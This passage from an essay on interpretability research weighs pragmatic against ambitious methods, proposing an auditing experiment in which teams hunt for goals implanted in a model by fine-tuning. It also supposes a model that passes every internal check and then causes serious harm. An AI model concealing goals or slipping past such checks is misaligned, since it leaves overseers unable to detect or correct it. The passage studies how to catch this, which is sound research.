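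Pragmatic researchers have said that success on tasks would persuade them of the value of ambitious research. The hidden-goal experiment could test this by giving some teams a detailed account of the model's circuits and others only probes, steering and the model's written reasoning. If the first group reliably found goals that the second missed, ambitious research would have passed the test that Nanda and colleagues set. A goal implanted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training, so the comparison would be most convincing with several kinds of hidden behaviour.

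The most damaging evidence against the pragmatic approach would be a model that passed every internal check and then caused serious harm through a mechanism nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can't responsibly wait for this evidence as they can for the other results.
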